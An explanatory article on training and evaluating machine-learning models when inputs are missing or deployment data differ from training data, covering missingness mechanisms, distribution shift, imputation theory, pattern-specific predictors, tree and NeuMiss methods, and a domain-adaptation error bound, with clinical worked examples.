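# Training models for missing and unseen data, and reporting how well they do

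## What missing data and unseen data are

Machine learning makes predictions from examples. A program takes in many recorded cases, each with some inputs and a known outcome (the label), and adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to the labels. People then use the model to predict unknown outcomes in new cases. Missing data are inputs that a case should have but lacks, such as a blood test that nobody ordered. Unseen data are cases of a kind absent from the training data, such as patients from a country not included in the study. Missing data are very common. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) report in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* that 18.2% of the values were missing from the records of one children's intensive care unit.

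### Training, testing and deployment

Developers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and score the final version on the test set. Deployment means using the finished model on new cases, and each use is called inference. The training distribution is the population of cases that the training data came from, including how often each kind of case occurs.

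The test score is an average. With *n* test cases, inputs *x*ᵢ, labels *y*ᵢ and a model *f*, it is

(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

and it estimates the expected loss on whatever population the test cases came from. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the three standard conditions for that estimate to hold: the model must be independent of the test data, the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The last is easy to check. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 test cases give a standard error of about one percentage point, and 100,000 cases give about a tenth of a point. But if a developer made the test set by setting aside a random part of the original data, all that extra precision is about the training distribution. The accuracy at some other hospital stays as uncertain as it was.

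Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine mostly for its sickest patients. A model can then predict illness from the look of a portable X-ray, and it will do well on a random test set because the test images reflect the same practice. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) makes the general point that when test and training data share a distribution, every correlation from training reappears in the test. The correlation would not hold at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everybody, and a random test set from the first hospital would not reveal this.

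Violations of the independence condition are harder to notice. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises developers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Another textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), warns that any decision based on test results, including the choice of one published method over another, makes the test set part of development, and that almost everybody makes such decisions.

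### Overfitting and its remedies

A model overfits when it matches accidents of the training sample that do not recur in new cases from the same population. A flexible model and a small sample make this likely. Three remedies are usual:

- Regularisation adds a penalty for complexity to the quantity that training minimises. In the LASSO, a common version for linear models, training minimises the average loss plus λ Σ|*w*ⱼ|, where the *w*ⱼ are the model's weights and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero.
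- Early stopping ends training when the error on the validation set stops falling, even if the error on the training set would go on falling.
- Cross-validation cuts the training data into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once for scoring. Developers use the average score to choose settings such as λ.

These methods all address the same problem: a finite sample differs from its population by chance. More data from the same population would also reduce this problem, and unlimited data would remove it. None of the methods adds cases from outside that population. For example, a model trained on a million daytime photographs with a perfectly chosen λ has still not been trained on any night-time photographs.

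How developers split the data matters a little. Digitale and colleagues trained their model on the earlier intubations and tested it on the latest quarter, with no patient in both sets, so their score reflects some change over time, but it still comes from one unit in one hospital. External validation means testing the finished model on data from a place or period that supplied none of its training data.

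### Three gaps that need different treatment

People use "missing data" for at least three situations. In the mildest, a case lacks some values. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses 39 blood measurements that hospitals rarely take all at once, so nearly every patient is missing some, and which ones are missing varies between patients. A case's missingness pattern is the list of which inputs are present and which are absent.

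A whole type of input, or modality, can also be missing. A camera may fail and leave only the radar, or a model may receive a heart tracing without the patient's symptoms or blood results. This is harder to compensate for, because the remaining inputs may contain no information about what the missing one would have shown.

In the third situation, every input is present, but the case is of a kind that wasn't in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Such cases are called out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution than the training data.

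### Why values are missing

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin sorted the causes of missing values into three classes that are still standard. *M* denotes the missingness pattern, *X*obs the recorded values and *X*mis the true values of the missing entries. Stef van Buuren illustrates the classes with a weighing scale in his textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** *P*(*M* | *X*obs, *X*mis) = *P*(*M*). The scale's battery runs out, and some weights go unrecorded through bad luck.
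- **Missing at random (MAR):** *P*(*M* | *X*obs, *X*mis) = *P*(*M* | *X*obs). The scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and somebody wrote down the surface each time.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the probability still depends on *X*mis after *X*obs is known. The scale fails more often under heavy objects, so the blanks are mostly high weights.

The names can mislead, since data that are "missing at random" can still be missing in a strong pattern. A bigger problem is that nobody can tell MAR from MNAR by inspecting the data, because the difference depends on the missing values. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, note that under MNAR the usual statistical methods need an explicit model of why values are missing, and that in practice no one can check whether that model is valid.

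In medicine, MNAR seems the safer assumption. In an example from Digitale and colleagues, a doctor who expects a normal lactate level does not order the test. Older hospital records show traces of such decisions. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that, for 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that patients with life-threatening disease had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

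The fact that a value is missing can therefore help predict the outcome. Catoire and colleagues describe an emergency department that wants to know whether a patient with a head injury takes blood thinners. A patient with a serious brain injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer suggests that such an injury is more likely. The best prediction can therefore differ between missingness patterns, even when the recorded values are the same. Developers can give the model this information through a missingness indicator, an extra input that records whether a value was observed. Imputation, which fills the blank with a substitute such as the average, may hide it.

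### How the population can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases in deployment. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out the usual classification, which starts from two ways of factoring the joint probability of inputs *X* and outcome *Y*:

*P*(*X*, *Y*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*) *P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *Y*) *P*(*Y*).

Under **covariate shift**, the input distribution *P*(*X*) changes between training and deployment, but *P*(*Y* | *X*) does not. In the example of day and night images, the lighting changes but a pedestrian should still be labelled as a pedestrian. A model that had the true *P*(*Y* | *X*) for every input would need no correction. Real models approximate it well only where they had many training cases, so some methods reweight the training cases to resemble the deployment data.

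Under **label shift**, the outcome frequencies *P*(*Y*) change but *P*(*X* | *Y*) does not. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of a prevention campaign that makes an infection rarer but does not change the clinical picture of those who catch it. A model trained on data from before the campaign will overstate the risk.

Under **concept shift**, *P*(*Y* | *X*) itself changes. For example, after a new drug arrives, patients with the same symptoms and blood results now mostly recover. This is probably the worst of the three shifts, because the model was built to estimate *P*(*Y* | *X*).

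**Missingness shift** is a change in which values are missing, or in why they are missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives an example from the records of a regional healthcare provider. Only 40.5% of 121,329 adults who had taken a COVID-19 test were recorded as vaccinated, while public data put the share of the region's adults with at least one dose between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many of the others had presumably been vaccinated at pharmacies that never informed the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in patients' health.

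Zhou and colleagues also proved that missingness shift is relatively benign if the model receives missingness indicators and values go missing either completely at random or for reasons that depend only on inputs that are always present. The shift is then a form of covariate shift, meaning that the right prediction for a given set of recorded inputs and indicators stays the same. The vaccination records have no such indicators, because "not vaccinated" and "nobody wrote it down" look identical in them.

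A changed population and a broken record can also look alike. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a step that joins two database tables may have failed and filled the activity columns with zeros. In that case, subscribers are as loyal as before, but the model receives "zero activity" for people who stay. This looks like concept shift, although the customers haven't changed.

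### A hospital that tests one patient in five

An invented example illustrates several of these definitions. A hospital has 1,000 patients who might have a certain disease. Doctors give 200 of them a definitive test, and 80 of those 200 (40%) are ill. Of the 800 untested patients, 40 (5%) are ill. Overall, 120 of the 1,000 patients (12%) are ill.

The difference between 40% and 5% comes from the doctors' judgement. They tested 80 of the 120 ill patients and only 120 of the 880 well ones, so an ill patient was about 4.9 times as likely to get a test. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the overall odds of illness, 120/880, by that ratio gives odds of about 2 to 3 among the tested patients, which is 40%.

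A developer fits a model to the tested patients, the only ones with a diagnosis on file. Suppose for simplicity that the recorded inputs do not separate the ill from the well, so the model gives everyone a 40% chance of being ill. This matches the illness rate in a random test set drawn from the tested patients. But the model also predicts that 320 of the 800 untested patients are ill, when only 40 are.

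The developer could not have found the 5% in those data either. In *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) point out that, without further assumptions, all of the untested patients could have the disease, or none of them. The overall rate in the example could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 88%. One of their remedies is to use outside information about the prevalence of the disease in the whole population. Somebody who knows that 12% of all patients are ill, or 120 people, can subtract the 80 known cases, which leaves 40 among the 800 untested patients, or 5%.

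Suppose instead that the hospital follows up all 1,000 patients and learns every outcome. A second model has the input "test ordered: yes or no" and makes its prediction before any test result is back. It correctly gives a 40% risk of illness for yes and 5% for no. Then the hospital decides to test everyone. The patients are the same and 12% of them are ill, but the model now gives all 1,000 a risk of 40%. The 200 whom doctors would have tested under the old rule still fall ill at the old rate, but the record no longer distinguishes them from the other 800, so the correct risk for every patient, given the model's input, is 12%. This is missingness shift, and the indicator did not protect against it because the doctors had chosen whom to test by signs that nobody recorded.

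In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found a real case worse than the invented one. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) of emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models had to predict which patients would then have a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Their AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so chance is 0.5. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the same models scored 0.381 to 0.478 for major cardiac events within 30 days. Because the two outcomes differ, the gap between the scores doesn't measure exactly how much performance fell. But a score below 0.5 means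 that patients whom the model ranked as safer tended to do worse.

Schubert and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors catheterise a patient with a normal tracing only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood marker. Among catheterised patients, a normal tracing can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only tracings learns to treat it as a sign of danger. The researchers also trained models on types of heart attack more directly tied to the ECG, and these kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the tracing normal, fell to 0.310. In their simulation, the ranking reversed only when selective testing and undetectable disease were both present.

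### Three simple measures

The **accuracy gap** is the accuracy on test cases from the training distribution minus the accuracy on cases from deployment conditions. **Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. **Calibration** is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% probability of being ill are ill.

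The second hospital model shows why one of these measures is not enough. If a patient is called ill only when the predicted probability is above 50%, the model calls everyone well. That is right for 88% of all patients, 95% of the untested and 60% of the tested, so worst-group accuracy is 60%. When the hospital starts to test everyone, the model still calls everyone well and is still right 88% of the time, so the accuracy gap is zero. But its probabilities are now badly calibrated, because it predicts that 40% of patients are ill when 12% are. A hospital that used those probabilities to plan beds would prepare for 400 of every 1,000 patients when 120 will need one.

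### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical result holds for every case that meets its assumptions, and it can prove that a goal is impossible. But it cannot establish that a given hospital meets those assumptions. For example, the proof by Zhou and colleagues applies if the reasons values go missing are recorded, which depends on what the hospital's clerks and doctors do.

In a controlled experiment, the researchers delete the values or change the population themselves, so they know the cause of any loss in performance, but they learn only about the deletions they thought of. *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026) simulates sore-throat diagnosis and raises the rate of missing values in nine fields from 10% to 30% under each of MCAR, MAR and MNAR. It explicitly cautions that such specified changes are not external validation across actual clinics.

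Observing a deployed system, by contrast, means studying it under real conditions, but several things change at once, and the labels come late or never. A bank may learn of fraud only when a customer complains, and of a loan default only months after making the loan. Engineers therefore often monitor drift in the inputs instead, but according to Leest and colleagues, such drift correlates only weakly with actual loss of performance. Even when outcomes are available, they may cover only the people someone chose to test.

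Audits of published claims examine how other researchers tested their models. An audit can show that a score came from a contaminated test set, or that nobody tried the model outside the hospital that built it. It usually cannot show what the model would have scored on a proper test. Reporting rules show what a field has agreed authors should disclose, but a paper can follow all of them and still describe a poor model.

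## Theory of prediction from incomplete inputs

A model built for ten inputs cannot run when one is missing, so its user has to fill in a value or use a different model. People usually fill in the average of the missing input, but this often gives a worse prediction than the remaining inputs allow. Statisticians long studied missing values mainly to estimate model parameters. Much of the theory on prediction is recent, and some of it goes against the older advice.

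### A different best predictor for each pattern

Take an outcome *Y* = *X*₁ + 2*X*₂ + noise. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), their correlation is 0.5, and *X*₂ goes missing completely at random. When both inputs are present, the best prediction is *X*₁ + 2*X*₂. When *X*₂ is absent, *X*₁ still carries some information about it, because the expected value of *X*₂ for a given *X*₁ is 0.5*X*₁. The best prediction is therefore

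*X*₁ + 2(0.5*X*₁) = 2*X*₁.

Somebody who instead puts the mean of *X*₂, which is zero, into the full model gets *X*₁. For a case with *X*₁ = 2, the two predictions are 4 and 2. Leaving the noise aside, the mean squared error is 3 for the first method and 4 for the second. (Even the better one is far less certain than a prediction from both inputs, so a prediction interval would have to widen too.)

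The coefficient of 1 in the full model is the effect of *X*₁ with *X*₂ held fixed. Once *X*₂ is absent, *X*₁ also has to stand in for it, and the right slope doubles. If *X*₁ can go missing in the same way, there are four patterns, each with its own best predictor:

| Recorded inputs | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | *X*₁ + 2*X*₂ |
| *X*₁ only | 2*X*₁ |
| *X*₂ only | 2.5*X*₂ |
| Neither | 0 |

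In general, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is E[*Y* | *X*obs, *M*], the average outcome among cases with the same recorded values and the same missingness pattern. Each of *d* inputs is either present or absent, so there are up to 2^*d* patterns, each with its own function to learn. Ten inputs allow 1,024 patterns, and the 39 blood measurements in the cancer study from the previous section allow about 550 billion. Most of these never occur, and *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (Muller, Scornet and Josse, 2025) reports that real missingness is often concentrated in a few patterns.

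The four predictors in the table are all linear because the inputs are normal. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the best predictor is nonlinear. In it, *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + noise, and *X*₂ is exp(*X*₁) plus separate noise. When *X*₂ is missing, the best prediction is *X*₁ + exp(*X*₁), even though the full model is linear in *X*₁ and *X*₂.

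### What an indicator does in a linear model

A common remedy is to fill the gap with zero and add a missingness indicator. In the worked example, with *M*₂ = 1 when *X*₂ is missing, the linear model becomes

prediction = *a* + *bX*₁ + *cX*₂(1 − *M*₂) + *eM*₂.

For complete cases the prediction is *a* + *bX*₁ + *cX*₂, and for cases without *X*₂ it is (*a* + *e*) + *bX*₁. The indicator's coefficient *e* changes only the intercept, so the slope *b* is the same in both formulas. But the correct slope in the example is 1 when *X*₂ is present and 2 when it is absent. If half the cases lack *X*₂, least squares gives *b* ≈ 1.57, which is wrong for both groups. The average outcome is the same in both groups, so the best value of *e* is zero and the indicator contributes nothing. It would help if cases without *X*₂ had a higher or lower average outcome, as with the head-injury patients who are too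 ill to answer a question.

A developer can correct the slope by adding the product *M*₂*X*₁ as an input, which gives *X*₁ a different coefficient when *X*₂ is missing. With more inputs, the model also needs products of several indicators. For *d* inputs, the complete version has 2^(*d*−1)(*d* + 2) coefficients, which is 8 for two inputs and 6,144 for ten. In simulations, Le Morvan and colleagues needed about 15 training cases per coefficient to reach the best possible accuracy, or roughly 100,000 cases for ten inputs. The version without products has only 21 coefficients for ten inputs, so it remained a reasonable choice for small samples despite its wrong slopes.

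### Why almost any imputation can work

Filling every gap with the same number can lead to the best possible predictions, given enough data and a flexible learner. Josse, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* for one form of MAR, in which the probability of a gap depends only on inputs that are always present. A flexible learner here means a training method that approaches the best possible predictor for any population as the number of training cases grows without limit. Suitably tuned nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar training cases, have this property, but linear regression does not.

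The proof works because a continuous measurement almost never equals any particular number exactly. If the filler is 0, a value of exactly 0 means the measurement is missing, and the learner can treat those cases separately. In the worked example, it would fit 2*X*₁ where *X*₂ is exactly 0 and *X*₁ + 2*X*₂ everywhere else. The choice of constant hardly matters in theory, but it must be the same in training and deployment. If a hospital filled gaps in its new records with the new patients' average instead of the training average, the learned rule would no longer work.

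Two years later, in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues extended the result to every missingness mechanism, including MNAR, and to gaps in any number of inputs. Their theorem covers almost all smooth rules that compute the filler from the recorded values. The argument is geometric. With three inputs, complete cases spread through three-dimensional space. After imputation, cases with one gap lie on a surface, because the filler is a function of the other two values. Cases with two gaps lie on a curve, and those with three lie on a single point. Two such surfaces normally cross only along a line, where practically no cases fall. The position of a case therefore identifies its missingness pattern, and the learner can fit the best predictor for each pattern on that pattern's own surface.

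The word "almost" excludes rules such as filling in a missing *X*₂ with the value of *X*₁ and a missing *X*₁ with the value of *X*₂. Under this rule, cases with either gap fall on the same diagonal. A filled-in case at (3, 3) could have been missing either value, and by the table above the best prediction is 6 if *X*₂ was missing and 7.5 if *X*₁ was. No learner can get both right from the filled-in values alone, but an indicator would show which value was missing.

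Yes-or-no inputs also need more care, because a filled-in "no" looks exactly like a recorded one, as in the vaccination records. Josse and colleagues recommend adding a separate category, "missing", for such inputs.

### Why estimation still needs MAR

Textbooks warn against filling gaps with the mean, and they are right when the goal is to estimate parameters. If half of the *X*₂ values in the worked example are replaced with their mean of zero, the correlation between the two inputs falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, which would mislead a researcher studying how the inputs are related.

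Estimation aims to recover the relation that would hold if nothing were missing. When high values of *X*₂ tend to be missing for reasons that were not recorded, researchers cannot determine that relation from the data alone, so they need MAR or an explicit model of the missingness. Prediction only requires the average outcome among cases that resemble the new one and have the same values missing. The training set contains such cases with their outcomes, so a researcher can average the outcomes of all cases with *X*₁ near 2 and *X*₂ blank without knowing why *X*₂ is blank.

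Catoire and colleagues make the same point about deleting all incomplete cases before training. This generally distorts estimates of the relation in the whole population. But if the model will only serve complete new cases, training on complete cases estimates exactly what its users need, because the training cases and the new cases have the same pattern of missing values. The two literatures therefore don't contradict each other. The guarantee for prediction holds only if gaps in deployment arise in the same way as gaps in training, which is a strong condition.

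### How a perfect imputation can make learning harder

The theorem on imputation concerns unlimited data. With limited data, the choice of filler matters because it determines how complicated a function the learner has to fit. In the worked example, the best prediction at *X*₁ = 2 is 4 when *X*₂ is missing and filled with zero, but 2.02 when *X*₂ is recorded as 0.01. The function therefore jumps near *X*₂ = 0, and learners usually need more data to fit a jump than a smooth function.

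Filling the gap with 0.5*X*₁, the expected value of *X*₂, removes the jump, since the full model then gives 2*X*₁ by itself. An ideal imputation, the true expected value of the missing input given everything known about the case, solves the problem when the full model is linear, but not for most other models.

Consider *Y* = *X*₁² + *X*₂² with the same two inputs. Given *X*₁, the missing *X*₂ has mean 0.5*X*₁ and variance 0.75. The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the best prediction is

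*X*₁² + 0.25*X*₁² + 0.75 = 1.25*X*₁² + 0.75.

The full model applied to the perfectly imputed value gives only 1.25*X*₁², which is also correct for a complete case with *X*₂ = 0.5*X*₁. The correct function is therefore 0.75 higher on the line of imputed cases than for the complete cases right beside the line. Le Morvan and colleagues proved more generally that if complete cases can occur everywhere and the full model isn't already optimal on perfectly imputed data, then no continuous function is optimal on it.

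A developer could remove the jump by choosing a different filler. In this example √(0.25*X*₁² + 0.75) works, although it is a poor guess at *X*₂. For some functions, no continuous filler works. But the loss of accuracy may be small in practice. In the same paper's simulations with 50 inputs, half of them missing, a neural network trained on perfectly imputed data came close to the best possible accuracy in every setting, even though such a network can only fit continuous functions. By the paper's error bound, even the full model with imputed values loses little accuracy unless it curves sharply in a direction where the missing value is very uncertain.

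### Two things a model can predict

In their 2026 paper, Catoire and colleagues distinguish two targets that earlier work had often run together:

- The **missingness-unconditional (MU)** target is *P*(*Y* | *X*obs), the probability of the outcome given the recorded values alone.
- The **missingness-conditional (MC)** target is *P*(*Y* | *X*obs, *M*), the probability given the recorded values and the pattern of gaps.

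The two targets are the same when the pattern of missing values gives no further information about the outcome once the recorded values are known. This is true under MCAR, and also when gaps depend only on recorded inputs. But researchers who estimate parameters usually count the outcome among the recorded data, and under that wider definition of MAR the two targets can differ. For example, if clerks go back and complete the files of patients who died, the gaps depend on the recorded outcome, so the data can satisfy MAR even though a complete file is evidence that the patient died.

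When the targets differ, MC predictions are more accurate on average because they use more information, but they are the ones exposed to missingness shift. The hospital example in the previous section shows how large both effects can be. The MC prediction there is 40% if a doctor ordered the test and 5% if not, while the MU prediction is 12% for everyone. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well), so lower is better. Under the old testing rule, the MC predictions score 0.086 and the MU prediction scores 0.106. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the MC model gives all patients 40% and its score worsens to 0.184, while the MU prediction still scores 0.106.

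The MU target is harder to learn than the MC target. It requires, for example, the outcome probability for everyone with a certain value of *X*₁, including people whose *X*₁ was not recorded, and the training data don't show which people those are. Learning it therefore requires an assumption about why values are missing in the training data. The MC target needs no such assumption, because every training case shows which of its values are missing, but using it requires assuming that the reasons for missing values will stay the same in deployment.

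Catoire and colleagues describe a setting where the second assumption looks doubtful. Among 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, information on low blood oxygen was missing for 32.7% of the severely injured and 13.7% of the others, so missing information was associated with severe injury at this hospital. If staff began to measure oxygen routinely in everybody, that association would disappear.

### How the methods work

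**Pattern submodels** follow the theory most directly. The developer sorts the training cases by missingness pattern, fits a separate model to each group using only the inputs present in it, and sends each new case to the model for its pattern. In the worked example, a regression of *Y* on *X*₁ among the cases without *X*₂ gives the slope of 2. The method estimates the MC target and works under any missingness mechanism, provided each submodel has the right form. However, rare patterns have few training cases, and a pattern that never occurred in training has no model. A variant also trains each submodel on cases with additional inputs recorded, ignoring those inputs. This gives each submodel more data, but Catoire and colleagues show that in general the submodels then converge to neither target.

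Whether each submodel has the right form is a real question for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression, the standard method for these, turns a linear score *s* into a probability 1/(1 + e^−*s*). If that formula is exactly right for complete cases, it is generally not exactly right once an input is missing. Muller and colleagues proved that it stays close if the inputs follow a normal distribution within each pattern, which allows some MNAR mechanisms. The true probability then lies within about 0.036 of a logistic curve whose score is

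(expected score) / √(1 + (π/8)*v*),

where *v* is the variance that the missing inputs add to the score. Suppose the score is *X*₁ + 2*X*₂, with *X*₁ = 2 and *X*₂ missing. The expected score is 4, which on its own would give a probability of 98%. But *v* is 3, so the corrected score is about 2.7 and the probability about 94%. Filling in the expected value of *X*₂ would have made the prediction overconfident. For a strongly skewed input in place of a normal one, the researchers found that the approximation became clearly worse.

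**Marginalisation** keeps one model for complete inputs and averages over what the missing values might be:

*P*(*Y* | *X*obs) = ∫ *P*(*Y* | *X*obs, *x*mis) *P*(*x*mis | *X*obs) d*x*mis.

The developer fits a model of the outcome and another of how the inputs depend on each other. For a new case, a program draws many plausible values for the missing inputs, makes a prediction with each draw, and averages the predictions. An example from Josse and colleagues shows why the order of these steps matters. Let *X* be uniform between 0 and 1, and let *Y* be *X*² plus noise. When *X* is missing, the best prediction is the average of *X*², which is 1/3. Averaging *X* first and then squaring gives 1/4. Multiple imputation, which creates several filled-in copies of the data and pools the results, approximates the same average of predictions.

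Marginalisation targets MU and needs MAR, as well as correct models of both the outcome and the inputs. If every training case has a known outcome, MAR can be relaxed so that gaps may depend on the outcome, but not on the missing value once the outcome and the other inputs are known. The method needs relatively little data. For ten normally distributed inputs and a linear outcome, it has 76 parameters, compared with 6,144 for a full set of pattern submodels. In the 2020 simulations by Le Morvan and colleagues, this kind of approach did best with fewer than 1,000 training cases, but did poorly when values were missing because of their own size.

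**Imputation with indicators** takes less computation. The developer learns a rule for filling gaps from the training set, stores it, adds one indicator per input, and trains a single model on the result. Many imputation programs only complete the table they are given and cannot fill in a single new patient's record, so the stored rule is essential. With a flexible learner, the method reaches the MC target under any mechanism. With a linear learner, it has the slope problem described above unless the rule already reflects how the inputs are related or the developer adds the products. The indicators at most double the number of inputs.

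**Decision trees can handle missing values** without filling them in. A tree sorts cases through a series of questions such as "is blood pressure at most 120?" and predicts the average outcome of the training cases that ended in the same group. In a method called missing incorporated in attributes (MIA), the training program tries three versions of each question. It sends cases with a missing value along with the low values, sends them along with the high values, or changes the question to "is the value missing?" It keeps the version that reduces prediction error most. MIA is built into widely used software such as XGBoost. It aims at the MC target and makes no assumption about the missingness mechanism. But a tree's predictions change in steps, and the program chooses questions one at a time without looking ahead, so a tree may need many cases to fit a smooth relation. An older alternative,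 surrogate splits, replaces a question about a missing input with one about a related input. This uses the correlation between inputs but ignores the information in the fact that a value is missing.

**NeuMiss networks**, from Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020), in *NeuMiss networks*, try to get the accuracy of pattern submodels without learning each pattern separately. For a linear outcome and normal inputs under MCAR or MAR, the best filler for the missing inputs is

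μmis + Σmis,obs (Σobs)⁻¹ (*X*obs − μobs),

where μ holds the means and Σ the covariances of the inputs. In the worked example this reduces to 0.5*X*₁. The difficult part is (Σobs)⁻¹, the inverse of a different piece of the covariance matrix for each pattern. The network approximates the inverse by repeating a simple step, known as a Neumann series:

new *S* = (*I* − Σobs) × old *S* + *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. With a single recorded input of variance 0.5, the inverse is 2. Starting from *S* = 1, the steps give 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, so the error halves each time. Each layer of the network performs one such step by multiplying by a matrix of learned weights and then setting the entries for absent inputs to zero. All patterns share the same weights, and cases with one pattern therefore help the network to predict for others.

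As a result, the number of training cases needed grows with *d*² rather than 2^*d*. Going from 50 inputs to 60 multiplies *d*² by 1.44 and 2^*d* by 1,024. This result depends on strong assumptions: a linear outcome, normally distributed inputs, and covariances scaled so that the series converges. The design can also approximate one MNAR mechanism, in which the probability that a value is missing is a bell-shaped function of that value. For non-linear outcomes, Le Morvan and colleagues (2021) attach an ordinary neural network to the NeuMiss layers and train the two together, so that the filler adapts to the prediction task.

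### Five simulated scenarios

Catoire and colleagues tested several of these methods on simulated data with a continuous outcome and two inputs, of which only *X*₁ could be missing. The relation between the inputs and the outcome was the same in every scenario, and only the reason for the missing values changed. For each scenario, they raised the share of missing values from 0 to 70% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, each time drawing 1,000 new training cases and 1,000 test cases. All the models were linear and had no product terms. The last column of the table gives the result for multiple imputation and marginalisation, both without indicators.

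| Scenario | Gaps in *X*₁ depend on | MU and MC targets equal? | Without indicators, error close to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (MCAR) | Yes | The shared optimum |
| 2 | *X*₂ (MAR) | Yes | The shared optimum |
| 3 | *X*₁ itself | Only for complete cases | Neither optimum |
| 4 | *X*₁ and the outcome | No | Neither optimum |
| 5 | The outcome | No | The MU optimum |

Pattern submodels came very close to the MC optimum in all five scenarios, and so did multiple imputation and marginalisation once they included indicators. In scenarios 3 to 5 the MC optimum had a lower error than the MU optimum, as the theory requires. Indicators worked well even in linear models without products, presumably because drawing *X*₁ from its relation to *X*₂ during imputation had already supplied roughly the right slope, and the indicator only had to correct the intercept. Scenario 5 also confirmed the weaker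 condition for marginalisation and multiple imputation. The error moved away from the MU optimum when the researchers added training cases with unknown outcomes, and returned to it when they left those cases out. The experiment measures the benefit of using the pattern but not the risk, because the researchers did not simulate a missingness shift.

Their results on the 678 Bordeaux patients were more mixed. The task was to predict severe injury from age and three clinical signs. Pattern submodels did best overall, with a Brier score of 0.165, against 0.228 for multiple imputation and 0.299 for multiple imputation with indicators. Most of that advantage came from the 424 patients with complete records. Among the 15 patients missing both the oxygen and the blood-clotting information, the submodels did worse than multiple imputation (0.343 against 0.236), which fits the expectation that rare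 patterns leave too little data to learn from.

But 21.7% of these patients were severely injured, so a model that ignored every input and predicted 21.7% for each patient would score about 0.170. Both imputation methods did worse, and the submodels did only slightly better. Catoire and colleagues suggest that the version with indicators did poorly because it lacked product terms. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because that version also scored 0.298 on the patients with complete records, for whom every indicator and every product would be zero. Something else probably went wrong with the imputation models, so the comparison is weak evidence against imputation in general.

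## Theory of prediction on unseen distributions

The guarantees in the previous section apply to new cases from the same population as the training cases. No training method can extend them to every other population, because two populations can have identical inputs and opposite labels, and a model that is right about one is then wrong about the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes that generalisation to a new distribution is possible only if some relation connects the training environments to the deployment environment. Theorists have proposed several such relations, and some are much easier to check than others.

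### A bound on the error in a new domain

A domain is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital or one camera. Suppose a developer has labelled cases from a source domain but only unlabelled cases from the target domain, where the model will be used. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every yes-or-no classifier *h* in a chosen family satisfies

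target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

The source error is the share of source cases that *h* gets wrong, which the developer can estimate from the labelled data.

The divergence *d* measures how much the two domains differ, based on how often classifiers in this family disagree with each other in each domain. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between the share of source cases and the share of target cases on which the pair disagrees. For example, if two pedestrian detectors in the family disagree on 2% of day images and 22% of night images, then ½*d* is at least 20 percentage points.

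The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. If the best joint classifier is wrong on 2% of day images and 3% of night images, λ is 5 points. If another classifier has a source error of 5% and ½*d* is 20 points, its target error is at most 30%.

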